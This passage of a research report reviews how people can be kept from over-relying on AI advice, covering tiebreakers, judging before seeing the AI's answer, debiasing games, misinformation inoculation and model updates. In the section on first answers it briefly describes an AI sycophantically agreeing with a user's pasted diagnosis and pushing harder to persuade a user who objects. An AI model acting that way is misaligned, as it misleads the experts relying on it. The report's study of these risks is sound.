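These tiebreakers also did worse than the one in the example. At their success rates, the example's total would fall from 91.2 to about 86. Some of the ten tasks were very hard for people, including spotting fake hotel reviews, where a tiebreaker did little better than chance.

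The researchers simulated tiebreakers by combining judgements that people had already made without AI, so each "second person" didn't know there was a disagreement and hadn't seen a persuasive answer. A senior physician who hears that the AI is confident and a junior colleague disagrees may be less independent. A hospital could better match the conditions of the analysis by showing her only the scan.

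The extra staff time is considerable, because the first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The benefit was largest for the least accurate third of people (8 points) and smallest for the most accurate third (1.9 points). It may be worth having a hospital's best diagnosticians break ties for junior colleagues, since the diagnosticians would see only the disputed cases.

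### Answers too long to write first

Judging first is quick when the answer is short, such as a radiologist's "benign", but a consultant can't write her own market analysis before reading the AI's. She could instead record only her main conclusion first, or the software could make her answer questions about the AI's approach.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such questions in an experiment with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan of the steps it would take and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan. A second group considered how the result would change if the AI altered a key step. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

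Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. As with the meals, participants misjudged what worked best and thought the question about altering a step was more helpful. Combining the two exercises brought no clear advantage.

A question about assumptions may help expert evaluators by directing their knowledge at something specific. A consultant may notice that the plan treats online reviewers as typical customers, even if the draft reads well. But she sees the AI's framing of the problem before forming her own, so she loses the protection against anchoring that judging first offers. The drop in overreliance may also have come with more rejections of sound drafts.

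### Is it only the interruption?

In a blog post, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people use data, criticised the enthusiasm for forcing designs. She argues that if stopping people for a moment is enough to prevent bad decisions, they can't have been thinking much. She is wary of claims that a small nudge has a large effect, and notes that people are thoughtless for different reasons and may respond differently to the same interruption. She thinks the harder problems involve people who reason deliberately but start from mistaken beliefs.

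She also grants that interrupting people may work better than many alternatives, and that researchers should say so instead of crediting a clever explanation or chart. The meal experiment supports her, since a 30-second wait did about as well as recording an answer. To show that recording an answer matters, researchers would have to compare it with a pause of the same length.

Her criticism applies especially to experts. An online worker paid a few dollars may be clicking through the task, and a pause makes him look at the meal. But when a physician has examined a patient carefully and still reached the wrong diagnosis, writing it down won't correct it. If the AI makes the same mistake, the agreement will make the physician more confident in it.

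### Empty first answers and arguments in the chat

Judging first may add less time than one would expect. The veterinary radiologists spent about 190 seconds per X-ray on average in either order. But individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a comparison of only 19 people could have missed a substantial delay. Recording a judgment first adds little work for a radiologist who already reads every scan herself, but more for one who used to skim the AI's draft.

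An evaluator who knows that the AI's answer is one click away may be tempted to type any guess, and she will still be recorded as having judged first. Her disagreements with the AI then stop being informative, because many of them come from careless guesses. An employer could discourage this by occasionally withholding the AI's answer, so that the evaluator's first answer is final, and by checking how often first answers are right.

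The AI must also answer independently. If the evaluator pastes her diagnosis into the chat and asks for an opinion, a sycophantic AI may agree, and she won't see the disagreement that should have alerted her. The software should therefore get the AI's answer without showing it her diagnosis.

If the evaluator's answer differs from the AI's, asking the AI to justify itself is risky because it can try harder to persuade her as she objects. Her recorded answer may help her remember what she thought before the conversation, but it can't help her judge whether the AI's new argument is sound. She would do better to settle the disagreement outside the chat, by returning to the scan or asking a colleague who has seen neither answer.

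## Do the gains last, and do they carry over to new tasks and new AI systems?

Most of the training trials described so far tested people on the day of the training, on tasks like the ones they had practised and with the same AI. But a hospital, for example, that trains its physicians in March wants them to catch errors in September, in cases the course didn't cover and perhaps with a newer model.

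### Retention and transfer

Retention means that a person still has a skill later, and transfer means that she can use it on a new task, in a new field or with a new AI system. Training can produce one without the other. An auditor may remember for years how to check an AI's summary of accounts but never think to check its summary of a contract the same way. Or she may try the method on a contract the next morning and forget it by the summer.

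A test on familiar material, given the same day as the training, can't show whether the gains last or carry over. Trainees still remember the trainers' examples, and any extra caution from the training hasn't had time to wear off. They also know what the test is about. Critics of debiasing instruction stress this problem because people may correct for a bias when something reminds them of it, and ordinary work seldom reminds them.

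A later test needs an untrained comparison group, because people's use of AI also changes without training. In the personal-finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, self-described experts accepted less and less advice from an AI that advised them on every question. Their acceptance held up better if the AI sometimes declined to advise, though that difference was only marginally significant. If they had taken a training course partway through, the decline could have looked like an effect of the course in a before-and-after comparison.

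### Games and videos after two or three months

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, found that a single training session could reduce biases for months. In their first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. Both covered three biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The video explained the biases and how to avoid them. The game prompted biased judgements, showed players how biased they had been and gave them practice problems. In a second experiment, 238 people watched a different video or played a different game, both covering anchoring and two other biases.

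People were randomly assigned to the game or the video. The table shows how much each reduced their overall bias scores from their starting levels.

| Training | Right after training | At the later test |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| First video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Second game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Second video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

Right after training, people who watched the videos were better at recognising and naming the biases, but those who played the games showed less bias overall. This fits the earlier evidence that knowing about a bias helps less than practice with feedback.

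The gains also showed some sign of carrying over. The first game taught players to avoid three forms of confirmation bias, and the researchers tested six. Eight weeks later, players had improved on both the forms they had practised and those they hadn't. But the researchers tested all six with questionnaire problems, not with a new kind of work.

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later study by Rhodes and colleagues that included such a group. People who watched an unrelated video were also less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who played a debiasing game. Practice therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the gains in the table.

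Korteling and colleagues consider the finding on anchoring meaningless because the questions meant to measure anchoring gave such inconsistent results. Both the game and the video appeared to reduce anchoring for 12 weeks, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation. This finding would matter most to an evaluator, since an AI's answer can act as an anchor.

### A business case that students did not link to the training

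*Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the first game changed students' decisions when they didn't know they were being tested. HEC Paris, a business school, offered the game to students in three graduate programmes. In an ordinary class, the students also worked on a case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, in which they had to decide whether a motor-racing team should enter a race. The story and the prize money favoured racing, but two graphs, read together, showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. Different staff ran the class and the game, and nobody mentioned a connection.

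Some students happened to play the game before the class, and others signed up to play it afterwards. Of the 182 who had already played, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. According to the abstract, trained students were 29% less likely to make the inferior choice, but these percentages give a relative reduction of about 19%.

Students chose their own sessions, so the keener ones may have played earlier. The trained group scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking, but the difference in decisions remained after the researchers adjusted for that score and for grades. It also appeared among the 94 students who had played within three days before or after the class, who were probably more alike.

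The study is weaker evidence that the gains last. Of the students who had played up to 11 days before the class, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played 43 to 52 days before. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups, but the second group had only 57 students. That group did 9 points better than the untrained students, a gap that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval roughly −6 to 24 points). We can't tell from this study alone whether the benefit lasted six weeks.

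Withdrawing was the right answer, so students would also have done better if the game had only made them more cautious. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for how confident students were in their decisions, but a cautious person can be confident that she should withdraw. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but they didn't write significantly more against it or pay more attention to temperature. They may have become less willing to talk themselves into a tempting choice without getting better at finding the evidence against it. A second case in which racing was the right decision would have helped to show whether the game improved students' judgment or only made them more cautious.

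### Twelve studies, with one test of transfer

Korteling and colleagues searched for every study of whether the effects of debiasing training last or transfer. They screened 52 articles, and the 12 that met their criteria reported 17 experiments. Nearly all the experiments retested people after 4 to 12 weeks, and none did so later. Only the business-school study tested transfer in the strict sense, meaning whether people made better decisions in a realistic setting without knowing they were being measured.

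Most of the experiments found that some benefit remained at the later test, particularly after games. In three of the four studies that compared playing once with playing twice, playing twice reduced bias more. But 11 of the 12 articles were about games or videos, mostly aimed at the same few biases that matter to intelligence analysts. Korteling and colleagues suspect that researchers may have left unsuccessful trials of other methods unpublished. They conclude that there isn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions, and call for studies that last at least a year.

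Their one mistake about the business-school study is reading the 19% as the share of students who showed transfer. It is a relative difference between two groups. If the game caused the whole difference, it changed the decisions of about 13 students in every 100. This lower figure supports their view that the effect was modest.

None of these studies involved AI, so applying them to expert evaluators assumes that the gains also transfer to judging AI advice. It isn't clear whether training against confirmation bias would help or hurt an evaluator. If she is less attached to her first diagnosis, she may more readily accept an AI's correction when it is right, but also when it is confident and wrong.

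### How quickly inoculation fades

Research on inoculation against misinformation comes closer to the problem of persuasive answers. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. The researchers compared inoculation by a text, the Bad News Game and short videos, and gave some participants a booster after about 10 days.

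The table shows effects relative to a control group, in standard deviations. The formats had different outcome measures, so the rows are better for seeing how each effect changed than for choosing between formats.

| Format and outcome | Right after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: kept believing that climate scientists agree | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
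| Game: rated false posts as less reliable | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video: told manipulative posts from neutral ones | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days. Reading it twice seemed to help, but the difference from reading it once wasn't significant. The game's effect faded fastest. Graham and colleagues found that the game made players doubt true posts as well as false ones, so the effect that faded may have been general suspicion, and losing that would matter little.

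The video is the most relevant to evaluators because its test included neutral posts as well as manipulative ones. Of the three kinds of booster video, one repeated the original, one warned again about the threat of misinformation, and one reviewed how to spot emotional manipulation without repeating the warning. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 for people who had seen the review, about 0.25 for the other two boosters, and 0.23 with no booster.

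Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory matters more than motivation, because people who remembered more of the training also resisted misinformation better. This is plausible, and it suggests that a refresher for auditors should review how to trace a figure instead of repeating that AI can be wrong. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because repeating the original video improved people's recall at least as much as the most successful booster did, yet hardly improved their judgements of posts.

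People who return for a third survey may also be unusually conscientious. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* reports that up to 60% of participants had dropped out of one experiment after 30 days. An employer that requires everyone to take the later test might see a smaller effect.

### Spotting manipulation and resisting it

A field study on Instagram seems to show a much longer effect. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) targeted 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 with a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. They then showed users an invented headline and asked which manipulation technique it contained, giving two possible answers. In the first 10 days, 59.6% of users who had watched at least half of the video chose correctly, compared with 38.2% of a control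 group (403 people in each). Five months later, 66.4% of the video group (244 people) and 44.0% of the control group (432 people) chose correctly.

The study can't establish that a 19-second video kept its full effect for five months, which would be remarkable. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow full randomisation, and people who choose to watch a video about manipulation may already be better at recognising it. Only about 1% of users answered the question. Those who answered after five months were probably different people from those who answered at first, so the study didn't track individuals' memory over time. Because it tested only one headline, which was manipulative, it also couldn't show whether viewers had begun to see manipulation where there was none. Van der Linden and colleagues cite meta-analyses which found that inoculation in general improves discernment without making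 people unduly doubtful of credible content.

Van der Linden and colleagues describe recognising manipulation as only a first step towards resisting it. They note that people who recognise a technique in laboratory studies also tend to find misleading posts less reliable. But an evaluator can notice that an AI is flattering her and still be pleased enough to accept its answer. Similarly, the warning labels lowered trust in a sycophantic chatbot without reliably reducing its influence.

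Similarly, the tutorial that He and colleagues tested seemed to improve people's estimates of their own scores, but it may not have helped them resist bad advice. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the data for questions on which the AI was wrong. The tutorial made no detectable difference to how often people's final answers were right (an estimated change of −1.4 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0).

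Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) did measure resistance, in an experiment with 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 presidential election (*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*). Some voters read an article or talked to a chatbot that refuted rumours about either voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, while a randomly chosen control group received neutral material. Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumours. On a scale from 0 to 10, voters who had received the refutations believed the rumours 0.32 points less than the control group. The difference was still 0.20 points in a second survey one to three weeks later, which 4,385 of the voters completed.

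Treated voters were also less inclined to believe election rumours that their material hadn't covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. This is an easy kind of transfer, because all the rumours cast doubt on elections, so a voter could reject them all using one general belief. An evaluator has no such belief, because an AI's errors don't all favour the same conclusion.

The treatment also raised confidence in the national election by 0.16 points, but this gain was no longer detectable after the vote, when the result had shifted the confidence of both parties' supporters by much more. The same could happen in a delayed test of evaluators. If a hospital discovers a serious AI error a month after the course, physicians with and without training may all become more careful, which would make the course seem to have stopped working.

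### Delayed tests with professionals

A limited search found no trial that trained professionals to resist deference to AI and tested them again weeks or months later, though the medical literature may contain one. In the nearest studies, Sauer and colleagues retested non-experts after a week, and Clerc and colleagues retested school pupils after two days. The hospital phishing trial is also close, but it didn't involve AI advice.

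Without such a trial, the debiasing games offer some hope that benefits could last a few months, while the inoculation experiments suggest planning a refresher within weeks. Neither shows how long a physician would keep checking AI answers, because her situation differs from the participants'. She sees AI output every day, which gives her constant practice, but most of it is probably sound, so she may come to see checking as a waste of time.

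### When a new model replaces the old one

Even if evaluators retain a skill, it can become outdated. Medical students who learn to read X-rays can expect a fracture to look much the same in ten years, but an AI's mistakes can change whenever its supplier updates the model. The two trials in which physicians in Pakistan received advice with planted errors already used different models, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1.

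People can be slow to notice that an AI has changed. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which players chose a chess move, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. For some players, the share of good suggestions fell from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 rounds. Their final choices were right 69.6% of the time in the ten rounds before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. Their first choices, made without the AI, showed no comparable drop. The players had apparently learnt to trust the AI and kept trusting it for too long, though they had only ten rounds to adjust.

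A new model will probably be better than the old one, in which case the danger is that evaluators will resist it too much. Liu reanalysed a study of 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology. They kept their first answer about 85% of the time when it was right and the AI's was wrong, but switched only about 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right.

Suppose an evaluator with these habits disagrees with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions. If the AI is right on 20 of them, she ends up with about 70 right answers (2 from switching and 68 from keeping her own), compared with 20 if she always accepted the AI's answer. If its successor is right on 60 of 100 such questions and her habits don't change, she gets only about 40 right, compared with 60 if she always accepted its answer.

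The problem is harder if the new model makes fewer errors but on different topics. Suppose 20 of the old model's 100 answers were flawed, and 16 of those were among its 30 answers about drug doses. A physician who had learnt this could check only the doses, catching 16 errors and missing 4. The new model makes only 10 errors, 3 about doses and 7 about other things. If she still checks only the doses, she catches 3 errors and misses 7, which is more than she missed with the old model, even though the new one makes half as many.

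Real successors won't always be this difficult, and some weaknesses may persist from one model to the next. But the better the new model is, the longer it takes to find out whether they have. If 2% of a model's answers are flawed, a hospital has to check about 1,500 answers to collect 30 errors, which is barely enough to see where they cluster. The supplier may have replaced the model again by then.

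Some of what training teaches should still apply when the model changes, such as the findings that distinguish two diseases or the habit of tracing a figure back to the accounts. Lessons about where a particular model fails, or how far to trust its confident tone, are the most likely to mislead later. A course could teach these model-specific lessons separately and give them an expiry date. A short session using real errors from the new model could then replace them without repeating the rest of the course.

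### After the procedure is no longer enforced

The judgement-first procedure avoids much of this problem while software enforces it, because the evaluator can record her own answer first without knowing anything about the model. But her hospital may switch the software off to save time, or she may move to one without it. Even if the procedure works, she may not keep judging first without the software.

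A radiologist who has looked at the scan before seeing the AI's answer every day for a year may keep doing so out of habit, especially if she worked that way before the hospital had AI. She may also have seen cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong, which gives her a reason to form her own view.

But enforcement may teach her less than it seems to. If the software always hides the AI's answer, she practises giving her own but never choosing to look away from the AI's. Once the AI's answer appears beside the scan, looking away takes effort, and the benefit is hard to see because nobody tells her which mistakes she has avoided. Medical students who had to remember similar checks for themselves made no fewer errors, and the physicians who had the traffic light were never tested without it.

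She might also keep only part of the habit, still glancing at the scan first but no longer writing down what she thinks. A vague impression is easy to reconcile with whatever answer the AI gives, so she would no longer notice many of the cases where she disagrees with it.

A hospital could test whether the habit lasts by switching off enforcement for a randomly chosen half of its radiologists after a few months. If the AI's answer stayed behind a button, the software could record how long each radiologist studied the scan before pressing it. Together with a comparison of how well the two groups told sound answers from flawed ones, these times would show whether the habit had lasted and still helped. Until this is tested, hospitals that find the procedure useful would be safer leaving enforcement on.
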